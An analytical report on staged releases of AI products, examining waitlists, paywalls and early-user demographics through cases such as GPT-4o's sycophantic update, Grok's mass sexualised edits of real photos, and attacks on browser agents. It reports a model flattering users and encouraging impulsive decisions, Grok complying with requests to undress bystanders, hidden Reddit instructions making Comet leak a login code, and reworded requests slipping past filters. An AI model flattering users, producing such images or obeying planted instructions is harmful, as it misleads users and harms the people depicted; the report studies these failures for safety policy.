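By the time the extension reached every paid plan in 2026, Claude could also act without asking the user to approve each step. A classifier, a program that sorts safe actions from unsafe ones, now checks each action against the user's request. The product had stronger defences than the pilot version, but it could also do more damage if they failed. Although Anthropic ran all these tests itself, this launch comes closest of those here to matching the third premise, because it involved a known danger, published measurements and repairs between stages.

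### The fault that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It had first run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, so the company completed the release on 25 April.

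The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some of the company's expert testers had said before launch that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the metrics were favourable.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, or flattery of the user, and were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management went ahead because users of the test version came back more often.

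More testers would not have helped OpenAI catch GPT‑4o's flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million, so even one user in a thousand would have been half a million people, and the fault was common enough for a much smaller group to encounter it constantly. But the company was counting approval and return visits as signs of quality, and flattery earns both, so a larger test would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. Bing had a milder version of this problem in its first week, when 71 per cent of users gave the AI's answers a thumbs-up while the chatbot was insulting people in long conversations.

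A short test is also bad at finding harm that builds up over time. Someone may enjoy a chatbot's agreement for a week but be worse off after six months of it. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI responded quickly. By Sunday 27 April it had judged the model's behaviour unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results were good, and to add an optional alpha stage for some updates.

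### Experts on staged deployment

Experts disagree about how much a staged release can reveal. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 specialists about 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. One was to start with few users and applications, and widen access as "rigorous monitoring" increased confidence in the model's safety. The researchers told the specialists to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them, which are generous assumptions for a product waitlist.

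Supporters argued that a staged release exposes unforeseen risks while their effects are still small, and gives developers time to adapt their safeguards. Several noted that staged releases are common in other industries and in software generally. Bing's cap on long chats is a good example of what they describe.

One objection to staged release was that some risks appear only with more users, or more varied ones, which is roughly what Google said about the rocks. Others were that staging does little to reduce the risks of models people can download, can create inequality, and may falsely reassure a company if the early stages miss something serious.

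Several experts also noted that bad actors can wait for the full release. A criminal who finds a weakness while the product has 1,000 users has reason to keep it secret until there are 100 million. A pilot without misuse is therefore weak evidence that misuse will be rare. Delay can still help, because the company may fix the weakness before the full release. But the company has to look for it deliberately, as Anthropic did, rather than rely on criminals to reveal it.

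The paper's list of eight priority measures includes safety incident reporting and independent audits before release, but not staged deployment. Depending on the type of risk, 70 to 91 per cent of experts agreed that incident reporting would be effective, and 62 to 87 per cent agreed that audits would. These are the opinions of a quarter of the people invited, only 8 per cent of them from industry, and Uuk and colleagues call for data on actual incidents. Still, the preference for audits makes sense if ordinary early users won't find the most important faults.

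### Turning a delay into a test

A company can learn something from almost any limited release, if only because users complain. To learn whether the product is ready for more people, it needs to ask a question that could have a bad answer, such as how often hidden instructions hijack the browser. Asking how people use the product is also worthwhile, and is how Microsoft came across the long chats, but no answer would give a company a reason to stop.

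The company also has to notice what a limited release reveals and act on it. Microsoft had the complaint from India on its own forum, and OpenAI had its testers' doubts before launch, but neither company changed what it did. It helps to give somebody the job of reading complaints and the authority to delay the next stage.

A threshold for widening access is most useful if the company sets it in advance, when it is less tempted to choose a number it has already reached. Suppose it decides that a fault must occur in fewer than one use in 100,000. It then needs about 300,000 uses without the fault to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low. If 1,000 testers each use the product 50 times a month, that takes six months. To launch in one month, the company needs 6,000 testers or a different kind of test.

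None of the launch announcements gives a threshold of this kind. Microsoft ended the Bing waitlist citing "tremendous customer adoption, engagement and feedback", which mostly shows that people wanted the product. Anthropic published its attack rates but no rate at which it would have kept the extension limited. Even with a published threshold, the test would have to be hard enough, since the 1.4 per cent in November might have passed a threshold that 16.7 per cent would have failed.

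Finally, the company needs to be able to withdraw the product or the faulty part of it. Microsoft could shorten chats and OpenAI could restore an old model because both ran their products on their own servers. Withdrawal limits how long a fault lasts, but it comes after people have been exposed. The faulty version of GPT-4o had been in general use since Friday when OpenAI began rolling it back on Monday. ChatGPT had half a million times as many weekly users as the first Claude for Chrome pilot had subscribers.

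## Paywalls as a limit on use and misuse

Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT's finance feature both went first to subscribers on expensive plans. A paywall can keep people out longer than a waitlist, because someone who won't pay this month may never pay. Whether it also prevents harm depends on how the price affects the people who would cause it.

### How a price could reduce harm

A price deters casual users. Someone who would make a cruel picture for free may not bother if it takes $8 and a payment form, so a paywall reduces harm that people do on impulse. It doesn't deter anyone who expects to gain more than the price, and it deters no one if the same tool is free elsewhere, even in another part of the same company's products.

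A price also limits the volume of use, because fewer accounts can use the product and opening a hundred accounts is expensive. The limit is weaker if those who pay also use the product more, as in the invented figures for keen users.

Payment ties an account to a card or a bank, which gives the company and the police a starting point for tracing a person who has done harm. People can avoid being traced by using false details, prepaid cards or stolen accounts, and a payment record is useless unless somebody looks at it. Payment is also a much weaker control than verified access, because a successful charge doesn't show what the customer intends to do.

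Finally, a paying customer has something to lose. For a person considering misuse, the cost is roughly

*expected cost = price + chance of a ban × value of the account + chance of prosecution × penalty*

Suppose a subscription costs $8 a month, a ban halfway through the month costs the user $4, and one abuser in ten is banned. The threat of losing the subscription then adds 40 cents to the expected cost of abuse. Losing an account with a large following may hurt far more, and a criminal penalty more still, but only if somebody is likely to impose it. When the price is low, enforcement therefore has to provide nearly all the deterrence for a motivated person.

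### Grok in January 2026

The largest test of these ideas so far happened on X, Elon Musk's social network. Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, has a public account there. Users can tag it under somebody else's photo and ask for an altered version, which Grok posts in the same thread. X first offered this for free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

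In late December 2025, Musk announced a one-click image-editing feature on X. On 31 December he shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and users flooded Grok's account with requests to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reports that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

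Most of the people in these pictures seem to have been bystanders. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 per cent were replies, nearly all by people who had not written the original post. In a separate sample of images, only 6 per cent showed recognisable public figures.

The Times ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper conservatively estimated that 41 per cent of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives a higher figure of 65 per cent, or about 3 million images over 11 days. The group, which campaigns against online abuse, also counted images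 of men and children, and it included any photorealistic image of a person in swimwear, underwear or similarly revealing clothing.

Because the group randomly sampled 20,000 images, chance accounts for less than one percentage point of the gap between the two estimates. Differences in definitions and methods must explain most of the rest. The group did not collect the users' requests or the original photos, so its figure includes an unknown number of images of people who had agreed to the picture or were already wearing a bikini. It also found 101 sexualised images of apparent children, which scales up to about 23,000. With a count that small, chance alone could put the true total between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

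Sexualised deepfakes existed before Grok, but on a much smaller scale. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies them, found that Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day in early January. The five other leading sites averaged 79 an hour, according to Nolan (2026) in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*.

### What the paywall stopped

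Late on 8 January, Grok began displaying a message that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images, with a link to a subscription page, according to the AFP article *Musk's Grok under fire over sexualized images despite new limits* (2026). Some accounts date the change to 9 January. A subscription cost $8 a month.

The Times reported a significant reduction in the number of images, and the Associated Press's *Musk's Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash to sexualized deepfakes* (2026) noted a visible decline in explicit deepfakes on the first day. Neither gives a percentage, but there are two ways to estimate one.

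*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, the European research group that published Bouchaud's study, reports that verified users made 22 per cent of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. On X, "verified" mostly means having the blue tick that comes with a subscription. If subscribers had carried on as before and nobody new had signed up, output would have fallen by 78 per cent.

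The other method is to compare counts by the same researcher. The Gentle Light's *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*, an unsigned news summary and so a weak source, reports that Oh's second count, made after the paywall, was about 1,500 harmful images an hour. That is also 78 per cent below Oh's earlier figure. The two percentages probably match partly by luck, since one covers all images and the other only sexualised ones, but a fall of very roughly three-quarters seems plausible.

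By the same two counts, sexualised pictures fell from 85 to 60 per cent of Grok's output. If that is right, the paywall deterred people who wanted to undress someone in an image more than it deterred other users, as one would expect if many had joined in because it was free and fashionable. Grok still produced about 36,000 harmful images a day after the paywall.

The paywall also covered only one of several ways to use Grok's image tools. Tech Brew (2026) reported that, within hours, The Verge found any user could get around it by selecting an image and clicking "Edit image". The Washington Times (2026) found the button still working for free users on 15 January, a day after X said that all image editing with Grok was limited to subscribers. Grok's separate app and website stayed free.

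The paywall still served a purpose despite those gaps. The reply account was the most public route, since it posted the altered picture under the victim's own photo, where the victim's friends and followers could see it. People using the app had to save the picture and share it themselves, which probably stopped some of them, but not those who wanted the image for blackmail or private use. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* pointed out that everybody on X could still see what subscribers made.

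### Payment as identification

X gave no public reason for the change at first, and xAI answered journalists with an automated message reading "Legacy Media Lies". On 14 January X described the paid limit as an "extra layer of protection", according to *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). DW reported that the purpose was to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. Gilmour (2026) noted in *X limits Grok AI image generation feature to paid users* that subscribers had given X a name and payment details, so in principle X could trace them.

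Henry Ajder, a British specialist in deepfakes, told Nolan that false details and temporary payment methods make this easy to evade. He also objected that identification only helps after somebody has made the image. The second objection seems too strong, because people who expect to be caught may not make the image at all. But identification only deters people who expect to be caught, and the evidence from before the paywall is discouraging. By AI Forensics' count, more than one image in five already came from users with a blue tick, most of whom had presumably given X their payment details. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, found altered pictures of herself on X and told Nolan that many of the accounts responsible were already verified.

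Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, accepted that the paywall might slightly reduce volume and make abusers easier to trace. It added that tracing offers "little comfort" when so few cases of intimate image abuse end in conviction. A payment record raises the chance of prosecution only if police and courts act on it.

The British government objected mainly on moral grounds. A spokesperson for the prime minister called the change "insulting" to victims and said that it turned a feature for creating unlawful images "into a premium service". Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that the Commission did not want to see such images, whether with a "paid subscription or non-paid subscription". A large fall in the number of images does not address this objection, because a company has no more right to sell an unlawful image than to give it away, and payment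 does not reduce the harm to the woman pictured.

The paywall is defensible as a stopgap, since X could switch it on in an evening and a good content filter may take longer. But a crude filter might have been almost as quick. In *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience, which investigates online abuse, reported that more than half of the requests it collected used similar or repeated wording that served only to undress or degrade people. It judged that such wording would be easy to detect and block without much effect on other users.

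### The content rules

X announced rules on what images Grok could make on 14 January, six days after the paywall. It said it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers, according to TechSpot (2026). It also blocked all users from generating such images on X in places where they were illegal. Because these rules limit what anyone can make, rather than who can make images, their effects need to be assessed separately from the paywall's.

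The content rules worked in part. The Times found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. TechSpot mentioned reports that the rules were easy to bypass. Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* reported that the public account had stopped posting sexualised images in large numbers. But when nine journalists tested the chatbot, its replies still included sexualised images of people, even after the journalists said the subjects had not consented. AI Forensics found images on Grok's app and website that were far more explicit than anything the public account had posted.

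AI Forensics also has the best before-and-after figures. In its sample from 25 December to 1 January, 53 per cent of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. By 13–14 January the share was below 10 per cent. This was before X's announcement or on the same day, and AI Forensics took the fall as a sign that X had already installed some safeguards. The paywall is a less likely cause. It reduced the number of images, but it could reduce the share only if subscribers asked for such images less often than other users.

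A rough calculation helps compare the paywall with a filter. On AI Forensics' figures, 530 of every 1,000 images made before the paywall showed people in minimal attire, and subscribers made 220 of the 1,000. If subscribers' requests resembled everyone else's and their habits didn't change, the paywall alone would cut the 530 to about 117, but it would also remove 367 of the 470 other images. A filter that blocked requests to bring the share of minimal-attire images down to 10 per cent would leave about 52 of them and all 470 of the others. Using both measures would leave about a dozen minimal-attire images.

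On these assumptions, the filter prevents more of the harmful images than the paywall does, without restricting other users. The comparison somewhat overstates the filter's advantage, because people learn to reword their requests and a picture can degrade someone who is fully dressed. The comparison also leaves out anyone who moved to the app.

### Three per cent of what?

Abuse continued after both changes. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) of Delft University of Technology collected 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as abusive, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the 50,041. Excluding 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94 per cent.

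The table shows why it would be a mistake to read the percentages as one falling line from 65, 53 or 41 per cent in early January to 3 per cent in March.

| Source | Dates (2025–26) | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | Images of a person in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec–8 Jan | Images of a photorealistic person in a sexual pose or revealing clothing | 65% |
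| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 Jan | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Oh, quoted by Nolan | One day in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | 85% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 Jan | Images of a person in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb–27 Mar | Conversations in which a user asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok made it | About 3% |

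The Delft team examined the request as well as the picture, and counted a case only if the user explicitly asked for something sexual and Grok complied. If a woman posts a photo of herself on a beach and asks Grok to add a hat, AI Forensics counts the result as minimal attire, but the Delft team does not count it as abuse. The units also differ, since a conversation can contain several images. Subtracting 3 from 53 is therefore meaningless. Fontana and colleagues had no comparable sample from before the paywall, and wrote that they could not tell whether abuse had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

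Percentages also don't show volume. If a paywall removed three-quarters of the abusive images and three-quarters of the harmless ones, the abusive share would stay the same. One comparison suggests that image-making on X fell sharply. Bouchaud estimated that at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in late December asked for an image, while Grok produced one in only 2.5 per cent of the Delft team's conversations. The comparison sets requests against images and uses different samples, but the gap is large. X could settle the matter by publishing daily counts, but it declined to give the Delft team access to its data.

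The study's 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4 per cent of those who asked for images. Of these users, 170 repeat offenders accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and nine people for a fifth. X had by then restricted the reply account to subscribers, so nearly all of these users were presumably paying and had their details on file. The risk of being traced or losing an $8 subscription had not stopped them.

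X hardly needed the payment details, because the requests were public and each showed an account name. Suspending the nine busiest accounts early would have prevented up to a fifth of the cases in the sample, if their owners had not come back under new names. A price discourages such returns a little, since each new account costs another $8.

An audit by Lefkowitz (2026), which Fontana and colleagues summarise, followed 43 incidents in which users had Grok sexualise a particular person. Lefkowitz identified substitute words that got requests past the safeguards, and argued that the paid tier made money from the feature without addressing the risk. An audit of 43 incidents can show how people evade a filter, but not how often they succeed or how many people the price deterred.

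### Agents on the $200 plan

AI companies have charged high prices more often for agents and research tools than for image generators. In January 2025 OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that clicks and types in a web browser, for American subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. In February it added deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, to the same plan. In July Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, for subscribers to its $200-a-month plan and some people from a waitlist.

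These prices were 25 times what X charged, so they should have kept out many more people. Some did not last long. OpenAI extended deep research to its $20 plan after 23 days, the same day it published the tool's system card. Perplexity made Comet free to everyone after 85 days. Operator stayed on the Pro plan until July 2025, when OpenAI built Operator's abilities into a new agent that Plus subscribers could also use.

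OpenAI controlled volume with usage caps as well as price. At first, Pro subscribers could run 100 deep research queries a month and Plus subscribers could run 10. OpenAI said the tool needed a great deal of computing power, which is enough to explain both the caps and the price. A cap of 10 also limits misuse more predictably than a subscription does, because it restricts even people who are willing to pay. Someone who wanted 1,000 reports for a disinformation campaign would need 100 Plus accounts for a month, which would cost $2,000.

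With browser agents, the paying customer is often the victim. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that instructions hidden in a Reddit comment could make Comet fetch a user's email address and a one-time login code. The attacker did not need a Comet subscription, only the ability to post on Reddit. Comet's price could not keep such people out, and none of the benefits of identification applied to them. It could only keep the number of potential victims small while Perplexity worked on the fault. (Whether those who pay for AI are better at looking after themselves is a separate question, about who the first users are.)

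### Attackers who pay, or use someone else's account

A subscription costs serious criminals little compared with what they can make. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. Claude Code required a subscription or a pay-as-you-go account at the time, but even at $200 a month, one ransom of that size would have paid for more than 200 years of access.

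That November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool to attack about 30 targets, a few of them successfully. The group had pretended to be doing legitimate security work. An attacker of this kind could easily pay for access, and identifying the person behind an account helps little when the victims' courts can't reach them.

Other attackers use accounts that somebody else pays for. In early 2025 Microsoft took legal action against a network that had collected customers' exposed login details, used them to enter AI services and resold the access. According to Microsoft, the network gave its buyers instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. In such a case the payment record identifies the victim of the theft, and the threat of losing the account does not deter the people misusing it, because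 it belongs to someone else.

These cases show that the price of a normal subscription does not keep out the people who intend the worst harm. A company can still catch them by other means, such as monitoring account activity, and Anthropic banned the accounts involved in both of its cases. Because these are only cases that the companies caught and chose to publish, they do not show whether paid accounts are misused more or less than free ones. That comparison would require the number of abusive accounts and total users on each plan.

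A paywall is most useful against harm that is common, impulsive and worth little to the person doing it. Grok's paywall probably prevented hundreds of thousands of images within a week, mostly from people unwilling to pay $8 to humiliate a stranger. Paywalls are least useful against fraud, extortion and obsessive targeting of one person, where the abuser gains or cares enough to pay. They reduce accidents and attacks on users only by limiting how many people use the product, and a free waitlist that admitted the same number would work as well.

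### When the risky feature is the product

Unlike a waitlist, a paywall gives the company income from whatever its subscribers do. This need not be a problem for a browser agent. If hidden instructions make the agent empty a subscriber's inbox, the subscriber complains or cancels, so the company loses money when the product does harm. Grok's case was different because the subscriber got the image they wanted, and the harm fell on the person pictured, who was not the customer and from whom X had no income to lose.

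When Grok refused a request, it told the user that subscribing would unlock the feature, so every blocked attempt to undress someone in an image also served as an advertisement for subscriptions. X also gained from the attention. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

None of this proves that X introduced the paywall to make money. Six days later it added content rules that also bound paying customers, which a company interested only in revenue would have had reason not to do. Those rules may have lost the company revenue. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) describes a report that sexual uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic, though much of that may involve fictional or consenting adults. Complaints to the US consumer protection regulator,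 obtained for *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'* (Novak, 2026), include the demand in that title and one customer's account of a refund amid a "mass cancellation". Complaints can't show how many customers felt that way, but a company that sells a feature partly on its lack of limits can expect some subscribers to complain when it adds them.

Pressure to limit misuse has to come from outside the sale. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation the same day, two days before X announced its content rules. In November 2026 two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). If the states win, X's owner may have to pay for harm that subscription fees did not cover.

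## Who the first users are

Paywalls, waitlists and invitations affect what kind of person gets access to a product as well as how many people do. The second premise is that the people who get access are less likely than the general public to cause harm with the product or be harmed by it. Testing this requires data on early adopters, who use a product soon after launch. Much of the available evidence instead covers heavy users or subscribers. These groups can overlap, but they differ in age, sex and income, so figures for one are a poor guide to another.

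### Beta testers of security software

The best direct comparison predates AI chatbots. *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users* (Stavova, Ukrop and colleagues, 2018) used records from ESET, a security software company that let anybody download its beta. The data cover beta installations in the second half of 2015 and standard ones in early 2016. The sample, which excluded ESET staff and duplicate devices, included 77,028 beta testers and 499,142 standard users. The installer recorded each computer's processor, memory, operating system and country. An optional questionnaire asked about age, sex, education, skill and privacy, and about 5 per cent of people answered at least part of it.

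Beta testers were younger than standard users (33 on average, against 36), more often male and more often IT technicians. They rated their computer skills only slightly higher, at 4.46 out of 6 against 4.18. A randomly chosen beta tester would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen standard user only about 56 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Beta testers were also more likely to open the screen for changing the installation folder, but only 2.6 per cent did, against 1.1 per cent of standard users.

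The beta testers were slightly more likely than standard users to have a slow processor and little memory, contrary to the stereotype of the gadget lover. They were also more likely to run the newest version of Windows. The two groups had similar levels of education and considered the data on their computers equally private. They differed most in where they lived. Mexico had the most beta testers, Iran had the most standard users, and only three countries were in the top ten for both groups.

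Stavova and colleagues concluded that the testers represented ESET's customers reasonably well, though they doubted that a smaller company could count on the same result. This resemblance is reassuring for a company looking for bugs, but it gives the second premise little support, because testers who resemble the public are probably not much safer than the public. The study did not measure harm, but it found that beta testers considered computers slightly safer from online attacks than standard users did, which could reflect either competence or overconfidence.

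The researchers also divided people into 42 groups by age, sex and education. Only two groups, both of women aged 71 to 80, had no beta testers. Just 113 of the standard users who answered belonged to those two groups, so ESET lost little by missing them. But a company testing a tool that reads bank accounts might want to hear from these women before a wide release.

ESET's beta was free and open to all, and a $200 plan could select users much more strongly. Companies also have commercial reasons to favour enthusiasts. *Introduction of Software Products and Services Through Public “Beta” Launches* (Mehra and Shrimali, 2008) models a company that can sell an unfinished version first. In the model, early customers enjoy having something that few others have, spread the word, and give feedback that makes the final version cheaper to develop. Such a company wants keen, talkative customers, and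 the model does not account for whether they are careful.

### How ChatGPT's users changed

ChatGPT's user base changed considerably after launch. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a 2025 study of the consumer plans by the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard. Among users whose names were typically masculine or feminine, the share with feminine names rose from 37 per cent in January 2024 to 52 per cent in July 2025. The true share of women may differ, since the method infers sex from names and leaves out people whose names fit neither group. The 37 per cent figure also does not describe the first users, because January 2024 was more than a year after launch.

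Survey data on users' ages go back further. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported on 5,119 American adults whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in February 2026. Pew has asked about ChatGPT every year since 2023, and in 2026 it also published figures on daily use of any chatbot.

| Age | Had used ChatGPT, 2023 | Had used ChatGPT, 2026 | Used a chatbot daily, 2026 |
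|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 61% | 31% |
| 30–49 | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| 50–64 | 13% | 37% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 4% | 19% | 7% |

In 2023, adults under 30 were about eight times as likely as those over 65 to have tried ChatGPT. By 2026 they were about three times as likely, although Pew had changed the wording of the question. People in their thirties and forties were as likely as those under 30 to be daily users in 2026. The early adopters of 2023 were therefore younger than the daily users of 2026.

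The same mistake is possible when comparing men and women. By 2026 they were about equally likely to use chatbots (50 and 47 per cent), but 27 per cent of men used one daily, against 20 per cent of women. Upper-income adults were still much more likely than lower-income adults to use chatbots at all (66 against 41 per cent). In June 2025, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*, 74.9 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree reported using AI in their household, against 46.1 per cent of those who had only finished high school.

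### Heavy users and subscribers

The meaning of "heavy" use changes quickly. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), using surveys from 2023 and 2024, counted anyone who used generative AI once a week as a frequent user, which described about 17 per cent of respondents. By May 2026, 65 per cent of American adults used a chatbot every week, according to SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026). Stricter definitions give much smaller shares. When Ipsos (2026) surveyed Americans in March, 16 per cent of those who had used AI in the past week had done so nearly every day, and only 6 per cent had used it "a lot" on their busiest day.

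The most detailed picture of daily users comes from Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. Of the 20,847 people they surveyed online in spring 2025, 10.3 per cent used AI every day. Among these daily users, 61 per cent were men, 21 per cent had a graduate degree and 34 per cent had a household income of at least $100,000. The figures for everyone else were 48, 11 and 18 per cent.

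Subscribers are a smaller group still. Bank records suggest that 2 per cent of American households pay for AI, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, or 3 per cent, according to Bowley and Wadford's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026). The two figures come from customers of different banks. Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens*, which uses card payments, reports that about 5 per cent of cardholders earning over $150,000 paid for AI in early 2026, roughly twice the share in the lowest income group. Young adults were the most likely age group to pay, but just under 3 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 did so.

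Card records miss people whose employer pays. Ipsos found that 10 per cent of adults had a Microsoft Copilot subscription through work or school, twice as many as paid for their own. A price does not select these people, because they never had to decide whether the product was worth it. According to Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*, people with employer-paid subscriptions are far more likely than free users to use AI for work, and those who pay for themselves fall in between. A launch limited to subscribers will therefore probably reveal more about how people use the product for work than about how they use it for personal problems.

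A product's first users also depend on which company launches it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, pooled three surveys from March and April 2026. About 80 per cent of Claude's weekly users lived in households earning at least $100,000, compared with 60 per cent of ChatGPT's, 37 per cent of Meta AI's and 50 per cent of all adults. The Claude sample had only 201 people, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

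Much less is known about the people on the expensive plans that got ChatGPT's finance feature and Claude for Chrome first. In the Ipsos survey, 165 people had access to a paid ChatGPT plan, and a quarter of them, about 40 people, said it was Pro. That is too few to describe as a group, and some were probably mistaken, since another 30 per cent of the 165 did not know which plan they had. A few respondents also reported subscribing to Clarity AI, a fictitious service on the survey's list.

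Wealth is a poor indicator of safety. A rich subscriber can absorb a $500 mistake more easily than a poor one, but may also connect larger accounts to the AI, and a high income does not show that someone checks its answers.

### Skill, appetite for risk and trust

*What Needs Attention?* (2025) analysed survey answers from 238 developers at Microsoft and GitHub and found that those who trusted generative AI, enjoyed technology for its own sake, felt capable with computers or tolerated risk were more likely to intend to use it. Trust had the strongest association. An increase of one standard deviation in trust went with an increase of 0.49 standard deviations in intention, compared with 0.20 for risk tolerance and 0.14 for confidence with computers. Years of experience made no detectable difference. The survey measured intentions and use at one time, so it cannot show who started first, but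 its results are a reason not to treat enthusiasm as a sign of expertise.

Outside the profession, the link between knowledge and enthusiasm may be reversed. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, found that people who understood AI less were more willing to use it because it seemed magical to them, even though they often thought it less capable and less ethical than better-informed people did. They tied the effect to tasks that seem to require human qualities. They measured willingness rather than sign-ups, and people with more schooling clearly use AI more. Both findings can be true, since having a degree is not the same as knowing how a chatbot works, and a willing person may not have heard of a product or be able to afford it. A free, heavily advertised beta could still attract many of the people who are most impressed and least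 informed.

Frequent users also seem to trust AI more and see less risk in it, a finding from earlier work that *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) relates to its own results. Perhaps experience has taught them when to rely on it, or perhaps people who already trust it use it more. Trusting a chatbot's answers is different from approving of AI. Adults under 30 are among the heaviest users in the Pew survey, yet 48 per cent of them expect AI to be bad for society, a higher share than in any older group.

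### Vulnerable users

Daily AI users are more likely than other people to have symptoms of depression, even though early users tend to be richer and better educated than the public. Perlis and colleagues found that 32 per cent of daily users had at least moderate symptoms, against 26 per cent of other people. After adjusting for age, income, education and similar factors, daily users had about 30 per cent higher odds of such symptoms. The association was clearest between the ages of 25 and 64, and it applied to personal use but not to use for work or school. AI use might cause the symptoms, or people who feel low might turn to AI, and a survey taken at a single time cannot separate the two. Either way, a company that draws its testers from daily users gets a group with more depressed people than their incomes would suggest.

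People who use chatbots heavily for mental health support are a narrower and more worrying group. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 about this use and classed 99 of them, or 5.5 per cent, as heavy users. Respondents who had thought about suicide in the past year had 2.4 times the odds of being in that group. Unlike other respondents, heavy users rated chatbots almost as favourably as human counsellors. The sample came from a commercial panel and does not represent the country.

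Not every study links frequent AI use with depression. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no association between the two after adjustment. Students who used AI for companionship reported slightly more symptoms, and those who used it to look things up reported slightly fewer. If that holds elsewhere, a company would learn more about its testers' vulnerability by asking what they use the product for than by counting their messages.

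Minors are largely missing from this evidence. Pew, Ipsos, Perlis and Ueda surveyed only adults. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) reports usage by age, but only for people who have stated their age, so a child who gives a false one or borrows a parent's account ends up in the wrong group or in none. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) surveyed adolescents and young adults, 13.1 per cent of whom had sought such advice, according to Ueda and colleagues. This shows that young people take serious problems to chatbots, but not how many children use products meant for adults or whether a limited launch keeps them out. A paywall probably stops some children who have no card, but not those in a household that already subscribes.

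None of these studies compares how many people admitted at different stages of the same launch caused or suffered harm, which is the comparison needed to test the second premise. Companies could make a rough comparison from their own records, because they know when each account got access and which accounts they later banned.

### Safer testers reveal less

Suppose that the second premise is true and the first users really are safer. Take a product that harms 1 in 1,000 users a month in a vulnerable tenth of the public, and 1 in 100,000 in the rest. The rate for the whole public is

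*(0.10 × 1/1,000) + (0.90 × 1/100,000) = 10.9 in 100,000*

If only 1 per cent of testers belong to the vulnerable group, the rate in the pilot is

*(0.01 × 1/1,000) + (0.99 × 1/100,000) = 1.99 in 100,000*

The rate of cases among the public is about 5.5 times the rate in the pilot. In a month, 10,000 testers would have an 18 per cent chance of producing at least one case, compared with 66 per cent for 10,000 people picked at random from the public.

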